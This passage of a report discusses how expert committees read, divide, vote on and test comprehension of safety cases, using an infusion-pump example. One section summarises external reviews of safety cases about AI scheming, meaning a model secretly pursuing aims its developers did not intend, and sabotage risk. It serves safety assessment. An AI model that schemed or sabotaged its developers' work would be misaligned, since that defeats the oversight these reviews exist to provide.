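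These are opinions rather than measurements of comprehension. The researchers invited 45 people, mostly personal contacts and attendees of software safety events, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually keen on safety cases.

### Words and numbers for likelihood

Writers often describe uncertainty with words such as "unlikely", and readers can disagree about how much risk these words imply. The psychologist David Budescu has studied this disagreement using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its likelihood words as probability ranges. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

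In a 2009 experiment, Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from one of the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the panel meant. The estimates varied widely and were generally too close to 50%, so people took "very likely" to mean less likely than the panel intended. Giving readers the panel's table of definitions did not solve the problem, but their estimates were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence. Budescu and colleagues found the same advantage in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

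Most of these readers were members of the public. Specialists may be more careful, but they also have their own habits in how they use words. An engineer might call a failure "unlikely" if it occurs once in a million hours of use, and a nurse might use the same word for something she sees once a month. The experiments support defining the word where it appears, as in "unlikely (less than once in 10,000 hours of use)", but not in an appendix.

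Numbers can also mislead readers when extra decimal places hide how rough an estimate is. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) warn in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that software can turn several rough estimates, such as "about 80%" and "about 70%", into a result of 73.3662625%. They consider "about 75%" more honest. Giving a range makes the uncertainty clear.

### Confidence for executives

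An executive who has to approve a system may read only a summary of how confident the safety team is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* advises AI developers to show that confidence visually where possible, because executives may have limited technical background.

A graphic would also need to make clear what its percentage refers to, because a safety claim may contain one probability and the team's confidence in the claim is another. The same paper compares this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past forecasts of this kind were right 95% of the time, that figure describes how far to trust the forecast, not how much of the day will be sunny. Likewise, the pump's makers might claim that fewer than one in 100,000 infusions ends in harm, and be 90% confident in that claim. An executive who confused the two figures could think that one infusion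 in ten was dangerous.

The advice to use visuals is plausible but needs checking, because people sometimes prefer a format that does not help them. In earlier studies by Labunets's team, students considered visual methods more effective than text, although the two worked about equally well. In an experiment by Sharafi and colleagues, people preferred diagrams to text even though they took much longer with the diagrams and were no more accurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats testing whether the communication was adequate as a separate task. An executive's remark that a chart is clear would not be enough for such a test, so the safety team could ask the executive which doubt would most lower the team's confidence and see whether the executive can find the answer.

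### What a mixed committee needs

These measures would also help someone reading alone. A committee has a further problem, because its specialists may each find a sentence clear but understand it differently. Labunets and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an air traffic management specialist complained that people use "the same words, but they think about totally different things".

When an assumption involves more than one field, one remedy is to state it in each field's terms. The pump's makers wrote that an over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm. If the report also included the two versions below, the engineer and the nurse would each notice something different.

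| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| The makers' | The over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm. |
| For the engineer | The pump keeps running after the alarm. The excess flow continues until someone presses Stop. |
| For the nurse | On every shift, someone must reach the bed and press Stop within two minutes, even if other patients need help. |

The nurse would learn from the second version that the pump does not stop itself. The third version describes her own work, so she could immediately say that it is unrealistic at night.

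Each of these assumptions also needs a named owner, who answers questions about it and rechecks it when something changes. An assumption that concerns two fields should still have only one owner, because two owners may each think the other has checked it. That owner would ask someone from the other field to confirm the assumption in writing. Boeing's four-second assumption about pilots needed such an owner.

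Naming the people responsible for evidence can also reveal weaknesses that a diagram hides. Hobbs and colleagues note that an argument drawn as a tree does not show when one problem affects several branches. They ran into this after issuing a safety case, when they discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. In an example railway case, they labelled each item of evidence with the equipment used and the people who had produced and approved it. A program calculated that doubts about one approver would cut confidence in the top claim by 68%, because she had approved almost all the verification reports. A committee that saw only the tree might have counted those reports as independent support. However, the example covers responsibility for evidence but not responsibility for assumptions, and the researchers found it tedious to add the labels by hand.

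The report should also have a single glossary for all fields. An engineer could take "response time" to mean the delay before the alarm sounds, a nurse the delay before someone reaches the bed, and a pharmacologist the delay before a drug takes effect. Confusion over "safe state" is riskier, because an engineer may think a pump is safe when it has stopped, but a patient who depends on the drug to maintain blood pressure could die if it stops. A separate glossary for each chapter would not resolve these conflicts, since each definition would be correct in its own field.

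Researchers do not appear to have compared committees with and without these aids. The argument for using them is based on how reviews fail, with some indirect support from the Japanese experiment.

### The pump passage rewritten

Suppose the report's original passage reads as follows.

> The pump sounds an alarm as soon as the flow exceeds the set rate. In a ward trial, staff responded promptly and every over-infusion ended within two minutes of the alarm. An over-infusion on a general ward, by day or night, is therefore very unlikely to last long enough to harm the patient.

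A reader cannot tell from this whether the pump stops itself, when the trial took place, or how long "long enough" is. The makers could write this instead.

> The alarm sounds as soon as the flow exceeds the set rate, but **the pump does not stop**. The excess flow continues until someone reaches the bed and presses Stop. (Owner: the engineer.)
>
> At standard strength, the dose becomes harmful after **five minutes** of excess flow. (Owner: the pharmacologist.)
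>
> The pump is therefore safe from over-infusion only if someone presses Stop within five minutes **on every shift**. (Owner: the nurse.)
>
> | Shift | Longest time until someone presses Stop | Time until the dose becomes harmful | Margin |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Day | 2 minutes (ward trial) | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
> | Night | Not measured | 5 minutes | Unknown |

The makers could have written this version without knowing how long it takes to answer an alarm at night. They would only have needed to follow the rule that the table has a row for every setting the claim covers. The nurse can then enter six minutes, which makes the margin minus one minute. Anyone on the panel can see the conflict without training in the other two fields.

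The changes do not all have equally good evidence behind them.

| Change to the passage | Basis |
|---|---|
| Times in a table | Experiments on people who read risk assessments alone |
| Figures in place of "promptly" and "very unlikely" | Experiments on readers of climate reports, who did best with words and numbers together |
| The hidden condition written out | One experiment with 20 technical staff, which changed the notation too |
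| A row for every setting | Reasoning only |
| Wording that other fields can follow | Reasoning, and practitioners' complaints about misunderstandings |
| A named owner for each assumption | Reasoning, and a worked example about evidence |

Even the new passage works only if the right person reads it. If a panel divided the report by subject, it might give everything about alarms to the engineer, and the nurse would never see the empty cell.

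## How should a committee divide the reading and reach its finding?

Committees often divide a report because nobody has time to read all of it closely. An air traffic control safety case, for example, can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). But dividing the pages can hide a flaw that spans more than one field.

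A committee can reduce this risk by working in a fixed order. First, each member reads the main argument alone. Specialists then examine separate parts and swap them. Finally, everyone looks for defeaters together before the committee reaches a finding. Nobody appears to have compared this whole sequence with another, but there is evidence for some of its steps.

### Reading alone first

During the private reading, members write down their doubts and questions. They should leave out any verdict, because people who have already formed a preference tend to discount facts that contradict it.

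A committee can follow the order in the GSN standard, in which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group divides the review of an argument into four steps and then adds an audit of the evidence.

| Step | What the reviewer does | In the pump's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Finds the main claims, assumptions and evidence | The nurse finds the claim about two minutes and the ward trial cited for it |
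| Well-formedness | Looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role | Each of the two smaller claims has a test or trial beneath it |
| Expressive sufficiency | Asks whether the writers left out anything readers need | The makers do not mention whether the pump stops or how long a patient can tolerate the excess flow |
| Criticism and defeat | Asks whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion | A daytime trial is weak support for a claim about nights |
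| Evidence audit | Checks that the cited documents exist and support the claims | The trial report really does record two minutes |

The working group advises reviewers to consider stopping when a step fails, since an argument may look weak only because its writers expressed it badly. A strict panel reviewing the pump would stop at the third step and send the makers two questions.

Members of a mixed committee will disagree about what is missing at that step. The engineer knows that the pump keeps running, so he may not notice that the makers didn't say so. Whoever collects the private notes should therefore keep questions that seem naive to a specialist.

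### Dividing the argument

According to the working group, the later steps demand the most knowledge of the field, so that is where specialists need to divide the work. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, describe a method that would let them do this. They break an argument into single steps, each with one conclusion, its premises and the reasoning that connects them. The assessor asks four questions about each step:

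1. Is it properly formed, with every unfamiliar term defined?
2. Are the premises believable and relevant?
3. Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge?
4. Does the step justify the level of confidence that the decision requires?

A committee can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient until someone sets the standard of proof. Holloway and Wasson compare American civil cases, where "more likely than not" is enough, with criminal cases, which require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A committee should agree on its standard before it divides the work, or its members may apply different ones.

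While judging a step, the assessor provisionally assumes that any premise with its own supporting argument is true, so specialists can work in parallel. The pharmacologist can judge whether two minutes of excess flow is harmless while the nurse judges whether two minutes is realistic. The committee then combines the results. If the nurse has rejected the two-minute claim, the committee marks it as unacceptable wherever it serves as a premise and reassesses those steps, working up the argument until no more steps fail.

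The method works only if the right person judges each step, so the panel should divide the argument by the knowledge each claim requires. These divisions may not match the report's chapters. Both the engineer and the nurse should judge the two-minute claim. The pharmacologist should list the premises she took from others, so that her colleagues know to return to her if one of those premises proves false.

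Holloway and Wasson write about a single assessor. They consider the method ready for a trial, but do not claim that anyone has used it on a real project.

### How many readers does each part need?

Giving each part to one specialist saves time, but the committee then depends on one person's judgment of each part. An experiment at the University of Melbourne measured how much these judgments vary. Fifteen raters with experience marking essays each scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used criteria that the US intelligence community applies to its own analysis, such as whether a report explains its uncertainties and argues clearly. The raters first trained together for two hours and settled their differences over what the criteria meant.

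The researchers then calculated how reliable the scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher reliability means that more of the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports rather than disagreement among the raters.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
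| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

A standard formula predicts roughly this pattern. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *n* raters has reliability *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is about 0.64 for three raters. Each additional rater increases reliability by less than the one before.

The researchers advise using at least three raters, since real intelligence problems are harder than the invented ones. They also found that dropping one criterion, about the use of visual information, raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as adding three more raters would have. A committee whose readers disagree should therefore check whether its question is clear before it recruits more readers.

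These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Three engineers could agree that someone will answer the alarm within two minutes and all be wrong. The raters also did the same task and had similar academic backgrounds, whereas a mixed committee often has only one person who can judge a given part. Three readers is therefore a reasonable minimum for general questions, such as whether a passage is clear or a conclusion follows. For a specialist question, a second specialist in that field would be more useful than two more readers from outside it. If the panel cannot find a second pharmacologist, it should at least state that the five-minute limit rests on one person's judgment.

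### Exchanging parts in the DeepMind review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a review in which reviewers read privately, divided the work and exchanged views. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One branch of the argument covered the abilities a model would need to do this, and the other covered whether Gemini had them.

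Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. Their expertise covered system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, and some had never worked on a safety case. After some background reading, each read DeepMind's paper alone and noted any doubts. Together, their notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found problems more easily.

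Two members then checked the logic of every element in the argument. They took one branch each, then criticised each other's work, recording their doubts as defeaters on DeepMind's diagram. A critic who has just studied one branch is well placed to notice where the other does not fit with it. On the pump panel, a nurse who had studied how staff respond to alarms could learn from the engineer's notes that the pump keeps running. But Barrett and colleagues do not report how many defeaters the exchange revealed, so its benefit is unknown.

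At the end, the team returned to the private notes and found several doubts that nobody had fully pursued. One was whether DeepMind was arguing that the model lacked a dangerous ability or that human oversight would contain it. Before anyone signs, any committee can do the same check by recording what happened to each private doubt.

Many of the team's findings concerned information that it needed and could not find.

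| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or meant it as research |
| The meaning of "severe harm" | DeepMind gave no definition or threshold in the paper |
| The system under review | The claim might cover the language model alone, or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
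| The setting | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How long the case stays valid | It covered immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind set no measurable condition for when it would lapse |
| Supporting safety analyses | DeepMind had not published a structured hazard log or targets for reducing risk |

The team had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. It therefore filled some gaps itself. For example, it took severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, much as the GSN working group advises.

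The review had other limits. The team applied the standards for a deployment decision to a paper that DeepMind may have intended as research. A document missing from the publication may exist inside the company. Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team credits for its results. No second team reviewed the same case with a different method.

### What outside reviewers can see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had much closer access to the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, concludes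 that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly but could improve some of the analysis.

In another report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The reviewers, who had also seen unpublished material for this report, concluded in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported its claim. This does not mean that they thought the risk was high. A safety committee should likewise distinguish "the makers have not shown that the pump is safe" from "the pump is dangerous", because the two findings call for different responses.

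Anyone can check the criticisms by Barrett and colleagues against DeepMind's published paper. METR could compare Anthropic's claims with nonpublic evidence, so other readers have to trust its account of that evidence. METR also names the version it reviewed and has promised to review the report again if the public version changes in ways that affect its opinions. A rule like this might have helped with the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software changed after Boeing's documented safety analysis.

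An independent trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the newsletter writer Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Searching for defeaters together

After exchanging parts, the committee looks for reasons the whole argument might fail. The GSN working group lists six qualities to examine, and the committee can turn each into a question about the pump.

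| Quality | Question for the panel |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the ward trial include night shifts? |
| Dependency | Could one faulty clock have affected both the bench test and the ward trial? |
| Definition | Does the claim cover only wards with unusually high staffing? |
| Directness | Did anyone measure the over-infusion itself, or only check that staff had been trained? |
| Relevance | Did the trial use the current version of the pump's software? |
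| Robustness | Would the patient still be safe if staff took a minute longer? |

The working group recommends specific criticism, because a comment about "lack of coverage" is more useful to the makers than one about an "insufficient argument".

All of these questions start from the makers' own argument, so reviewers may overlook a danger the makers never considered. Barrett and colleagues therefore worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

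In *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) suggest something similar for nuclear regulators. With help from an experienced assessor, they wrote a separate safety argument that an assessor could use to test the applicant's. Their argument's original top claim was that interactions between the reactor's protection system and its surroundings would not degrade the emergency shutdown. They say no applicant would make this the top claim, and an applicant might leave it out.

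Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to show in a tree diagram how a system's design relates to its operation, because the two belong to separate branches. The pump's flaw falls between those branches. The panel could write its own claim that "nothing on the ward can make an over-infusion last longer than a patient can tolerate". To support it, the reviewers would have to find out what stops the flow, how long staff take to respond and when harm begins. However, Gao and colleagues developed only part of their argument and did not test whether it helped assessors find more faults.

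### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four language models review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used the rules to write the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could describe some real problems, but they sometimes invented things or made comments too general to help the writers. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the models' reviews.

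The models in this test, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would make these mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of 2026 models. Yu and colleagues also scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but those scores do not show whether a model can find a cross-field flaw.

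A committee could still use a model to look for unsupported claims, undefined terms and settings that the evidence does not cover. It might prompt the committee to check whether the ward trial took place at night, but the nurse would have to report the six-minute delay, because the documents omit it. The committee should also not count several copies of one model as independent readers, because they are likely to make the same errors.

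### Combining the judgments

Members may still disagree when the discussion ends. Majority votes on the premises can contradict a majority vote on the conclusion, so the committee should decide in advance which vote will count.

Suppose three members each have an 80% chance of judging each of two premises correctly, and their errors are independent. The safety case is sound only if both premises are true. A majority judges a given premise correctly with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If both premises are true, a vote on the premises approves the case with probability 0.896², or about 80%. In a vote on the conclusion, each member approves only if they accept both premises, which has probability 0.8², or 64%. A majority then approves about 70% of the time. The same method gives the other rows.

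| True state of the premises | Chance that a vote on the premises approves | Chance that a vote on the conclusion approves |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 80% | 70% |
| One true, one false | 9% | 7% |
| Both false | 1% | Less than 1% |

A committee that votes on the conclusion approves slightly fewer unsound cases than one that votes on each premise, but it also rejects more sound ones. A safety committee might accept that trade-off, although it would have no record of which premise members doubted.

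Equal competence is an unrealistic assumption for a mixed committee. If the nurse has a 95% chance of being right about night staffing and her two colleagues each have a 55% chance, the majority is right only about 77% of the time, so the panel would do better to follow her. List and Pettit describe a procedure that partly accounts for such differences, in which different subgroups judge different premises and the group derives the conclusion, but the subgroups will not judge any premise that the writers left out.

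Votes also don't suit numerical questions, such as how long it takes to answer an alarm. One alternative is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Members give private estimates with their reasons, a coordinator circulates an anonymous summary, and members revise their estimates over several rounds. In an early experiment by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer with seven experts, the highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at first, but about twice the lowest by the end.

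Such agreement could result from conformity, so accuracy is a better test. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate judgments, two in which they did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. When a flaw crosses fields, the reasons matter more than the averages. The engineer would learn much more from an anonymous note that one nurse may have several alarms to answer than from a revised average of four minutes.

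If members vote aloud in turn, the later ones may follow the earlier ones. Advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommend whether to approve new drugs, often voted this way until 2007, when the agency moved to simultaneous voting. After the vote, each member now states his or her vote and reasons for the record. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the older sequential votes. They estimated that about half of the experts were willing to follow earlier voters against their own information, and that this happened in about 9% of votes. These estimates depend on a statistical model, because nobody can observe what the experts privately believed. Simultaneous voting is still an easy precaution, but it cannot undo any influence from the discussion beforehand.

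### Putting a number on confidence

Some committees may also want to state how confident they are in their finding. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how demanding this is, using part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The conclusion of that part depends on seven components all being true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer must be about 99.3% confident in each component.

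The reviewer can reach this figure in two ways. If the components are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven confidence levels, so each must be about 0.993, the seventh root of 0.95. The reviewer can also divide a total doubt of 5% equally among the components, which allows about 0.7% for each and keeps the total within 5% even if the components are not independent. With only 95% confidence in each of seven independent components, the overall confidence is about 70%.

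Separate lines of evidence can reduce doubt about a component. If two independent tests each leave a 10% doubt, together they leave 1%. But if both tests used the same faulty equipment, the doubt could still be close to 10%.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. They altered the published examples to see whether the results stayed plausible, and found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. In one example with 21 hazards, they changed the evidence about a single hazard from strong to very weak. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable under the technique. When they then grouped 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score dropped to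 0.08.

Simple multiplication does not hide bad evidence in this way, because one component at 5% keeps the total at or below 5%. But the total also depends on how the writers divide the argument. If they split each of the seven components in two and reviewers gave every piece 99.3%, the total would fall from 95% to about 91%.

Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that nobody has a trustworthy source for the figures that go into such calculations. They found little evidence that any of the techniques gives trustworthy results, and see no justification for relying on one to decide whether to release a critical system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes getting the figures from a Delphi exercise in which language models act as the experts, partly because other people could reproduce the results. But reproducible figures can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway note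 that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable.

A committee can use rough numbers more modestly, to choose which doubt to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests considering how much each doubt, or "defeater", would reduce confidence, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. Errors in the figures do less harm here, because a wrong guess changes the order of the work but doesn't lead the committee to approve an unsafe pump.

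### Writing the finding and recording dissent

A hospital learns little from a two-to-one vote unless it knows who was outvoted. If the nurse was the only member who doubted the night staffing, her objection deserves more weight than one vote in three. Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, can add their own comments to the committee's letters, so readers can see both the joint position and any objections to it.

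Reviewers can also report on each claim separately. Gao and colleagues list three possible results of an assessment, in which the reviewer agrees, disagrees or needs more information. The third gives a committee an alternative to approving a claim it cannot judge. For the pump, a finding with these features might read as follows.

> This finding covers version 3 of the safety case. The panel agrees that the alarm sounds as soon as the flow exceeds the set rate. It disagrees that every over-infusion ends within two minutes, because the pump keeps running and staff can take six minutes to answer an alarm at night. The panel relied on the pharmacologist alone for the five-minute limit. The panel does not approve the pump for use at night. The engineer dissents in part and would allow night use on wards with a second alarm at the nurses' station. The nurse and the pharmacologist want the makers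 to test that arrangement on a night shift first.

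## How can a committee's comprehension be tested?

Some of the people who sign the panel's finding may not have followed the argument. Asking them whether they understood it is the easiest check, but research on informed consent, in which people learn about a treatment or study before agreeing to take part, gives good reason to distrust their answers. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies and found that only about three-quarters of trial participants understood that they could withdraw at any time.

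Asking people whether they have any questions is a weak check of comprehension, because those who have missed a key point may not know that there is anything to ask. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, and most did so by asking this question. When other researchers analysed 82 recorded consent discussions, they found that staff had not confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, found a gap between how well people thought they had understood and how well they did when tested.

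### Four tests for one reader

A tester can learn more by giving each reviewer a task. The table shows four such tasks for the nurse on the pump panel, who at first believed that the pump stops when its alarm sounds.

| Test | What the tester asks the nurse | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining back | "Why does an over-infusion end within two minutes of the alarm?" | Her false belief that the pump stops itself | Faults in an argument that she restates correctly |
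| Thinking aloud | To say whatever comes to mind as she reads | The sentence where she fills a gap with a guess | Assumptions so obvious to her that she does not voice them |
| What-if question | "What would happen if nobody heard the alarm?" | Whether she can use the argument as well as repeat it | Gaps in her understanding of premises the tester did not vary |
| Planted error | To review a copy in which the tester has changed or deleted something | Whether she checks what she reads | Her blindness to kinds of error the tester did not plant |

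Medical staff use the term "teach-back" for asking patients to explain back what they have been told. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that interactive ways of informing patients appear to work better than others, particularly with feedback or teach-back, though few studies have tried teach-back in surgery. These studies tested whether the method improves understanding, which is easier to establish than whether it catches every misunderstanding. An engineer listening to the nurse's explanation would notice the mistake at once, but another nurse might share it. The tester therefore needs model answers from a specialist in each field.

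Thinking aloud seems to distort how people read only slightly. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that people who only voiced their thoughts did about as well on tasks as people who worked silently. Those who had to explain their thoughts did better, so a tester who keeps asking "why?" is partly teaching the reader.

What-if questions are the most direct test of the comprehension a safety committee needs, because a reviewer has to say what would change if a premise failed. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes a version that Rushby proposed for arguments in formal logic, in which an evaluator temporarily removes or changes an assumption and sees how the proof fails. With an ordinary safety case, the tester can remove or change an assumption in conversation and ask the reviewer how the argument is affected.

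Factual questions are a poor substitute for what-if questions. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) tested 175 young patients and caregivers who had read a form or watched a video about a medical registry. About 90% of their answers to the 11 true-or-false factual questions were right. The twelfth question asked them to infer whether they were eligible to join, and only about 35% got it right. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so many people must have drawn the same wrong conclusion, perhaps because staff had just taken them through a consent process. One question is not much evidence, and its wording may have misled people. But the factual questions alone would have suggested that nearly everyone understood.

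### A question for each of Hills's abilities

Hills lists what a person who grasps an explanation can do, and this list is a useful guide for writing questions. Suppose the makers have corrected their report to state that the pump runs until someone presses Stop, that someone may take up to two minutes to press it by day and up to six at night, and that the dose becomes harmful after five minutes of excess flow.

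| Ability | Question about the pump | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | "The pump keeps running and help takes six minutes, so the patient is in danger." What step is missing? | The dose becomes harmful after five minutes |
| Explain in one's own words | How would you tell a new ward manager why she can't use the pump at night? | Any correct account that does not copy the report's sentences |
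| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Tonight the nurse needs six minutes to reach the bed. Is the patient safe? | No, she arrives a minute too late |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Another drug becomes harmful after 90 seconds. Is the pump safe by day? | No, because help can take two minutes |
| Supply the reason, given the conclusion | The panel refused to approve night use. Why? | Excess flow can last longer than a patient can tolerate |
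| Supply a similar reason, given a similar conclusion | Another hospital safely uses the same pump and drug at night. What might be different there? | Someone always reaches the bed within five minutes |

A reviewer could answer the third and fifth questions by remembering the report. The questions about the other drug and the other hospital are harder to answer without understanding it, because the report covers neither. The tester should mark the reasons as well as the verdicts, since a reviewer who answers "no" to everything would get both safety questions right.

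All six questions test comprehension of the report, so even a perfect score would not reveal an error in the five-minute limit itself.

### Planted errors

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ* inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, half found two errors or fewer, none found more than five and 16% found none. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors. Short training courses made little difference, and a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

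These reviewers worked alone and unpaid, and approving the papers could not have harmed anyone, so a safety committee may read more carefully. But the results are a reason not to take an expert's silence as evidence that a report has no errors.

A test's difficulty depends on which errors the tester plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI systems. His first set was too easy, so he had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. The best system caught 71 errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Developers have since released stronger models, and people may miss different things, but omissions are plausibly hard for anyone to catch because there is no false sentence to notice. The makers also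 omitted something when they failed to mention that the pump keeps running, so a test made up only of wrong numbers would give little evidence of whether a panel could catch it.

A tester can choose realistic errors by looking at those that engineers make. Graydon lists 45 faults that William Greenwell and colleagues found in three real safety arguments. In 16 cases the reasons did not suit the claim, in ten the language was ambiguous or misleading, and in five the writers had left out key evidence. Faults that are hard to see may make up a larger share in practice, because three arguments are a small sample and the two reviewers each missed some faults that the other flagged.

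A reviewer could also find every planted error by objecting to everything. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better design, with one clean copy of each paper and three with planted errors. The tester counts false alarms on the clean copy. Each of the other copies has only four errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. A committee can't read the same report afresh four times, so the tester would have to use different reports or leave some chapters clean.

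Planted errors are also a hazard in a real review, because an invented number could end up in the approved document. The tester should put the errors in a separate copy, keep a list of them, and tell the reviewers about every one before they reach their finding.

### Questions that no member can answer alone

Even if every member passes these tests, the committee may fail to combine what its members know, so a test of the group has to include questions that require facts from more than one of them. The following would suit a panel that has read only the makers' original report.

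| Question | Who has the facts |
|---|---|
| How long can an over-infusion last at three in the morning? | Engineer and nurse |
| If nobody answered the alarm, when would the dose become harmful? | Engineer and pharmacologist |
| Which is longer, the slowest response at night or the time a patient can tolerate excess flow? | Nurse and pharmacologist |

The tester should first check privately that each reviewer knows the fact from their own field. If the nurse does not know how long it takes to answer an alarm at night, the panel will fail the first question however well its members communicate. If all three know their own facts and the panel fails only the first question, the engineer and the nurse are not exchanging what they know.

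These questions also hint at what the panel should be looking for. Testers can avoid this by planting a flaw that spans two fields. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a method they could adapt. The researchers edited papers to make one part contradict another, for example by changing a number in the introduction to conflict with a table. They made some errors that a reader could detect only by looking at the figures. A tester could similarly make a report's chapter on staffing conflict with its chapter on dosing.

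However, one careful person who reads both chapters could find that conflict. A test of whether a committee combines its members' expertise needs a flaw that can't be found without at least one fact that is missing from the report and known to only one member. The original pump report would work well for a new panel with the same three specialties. Each reviewer would first read the report alone, and if any of them found the flaw without help, the flaw would not count as cross-field for that panel.

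The tester can also check whether members know whom to ask. Each reviewer privately names the colleague who could say whether the pump keeps running, how staff respond at night and how the drug's strength changes the safe limit. The tester compares these names with the people who answered correctly. At least one question should be beyond everyone on the panel, such as how quickly the flow sensor wears out. Members should then recognise that the panel needs another expert, as the international reviewers of the 737 MAX did with maintenance.

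### What research on learning in groups adds

Education researchers have tried to measure whether a group learns something beyond what its members bring to it. In *Can Collaborative Groups Think?*, Gerry Stahl discusses an experiment that Elizabeth Cohen and colleagues published in 2002. In the experiment, 163 sixth-grade pupils in 39 groups spent a week studying ancient Egyptian beliefs about the afterlife. The pupils took a test beforehand, worked in their groups on products such as short plays, and then wrote essays alone. Three of the five teachers had told their groups how to judge a product.

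The pupils' scores on the first test did not predict the quality of their group's product. Groups did better if they knew the criteria and spent more of their discussion on the content and on evaluating their own work. Pupils whose groups made better products also tended to write better individual essays. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the learning had come from "the group as a whole".

Stahl finds this evidence suggestive but indirect. The researchers counted remarks by type and combined the counts, which could hide relationships between particular pupils. They did not analyse how an idea developed from one remark to the next. He also thinks it unsurprising that criteria for judging group work affected the group work first. A test of facts about Egypt may also be a poor predictor of who can stage a good play.

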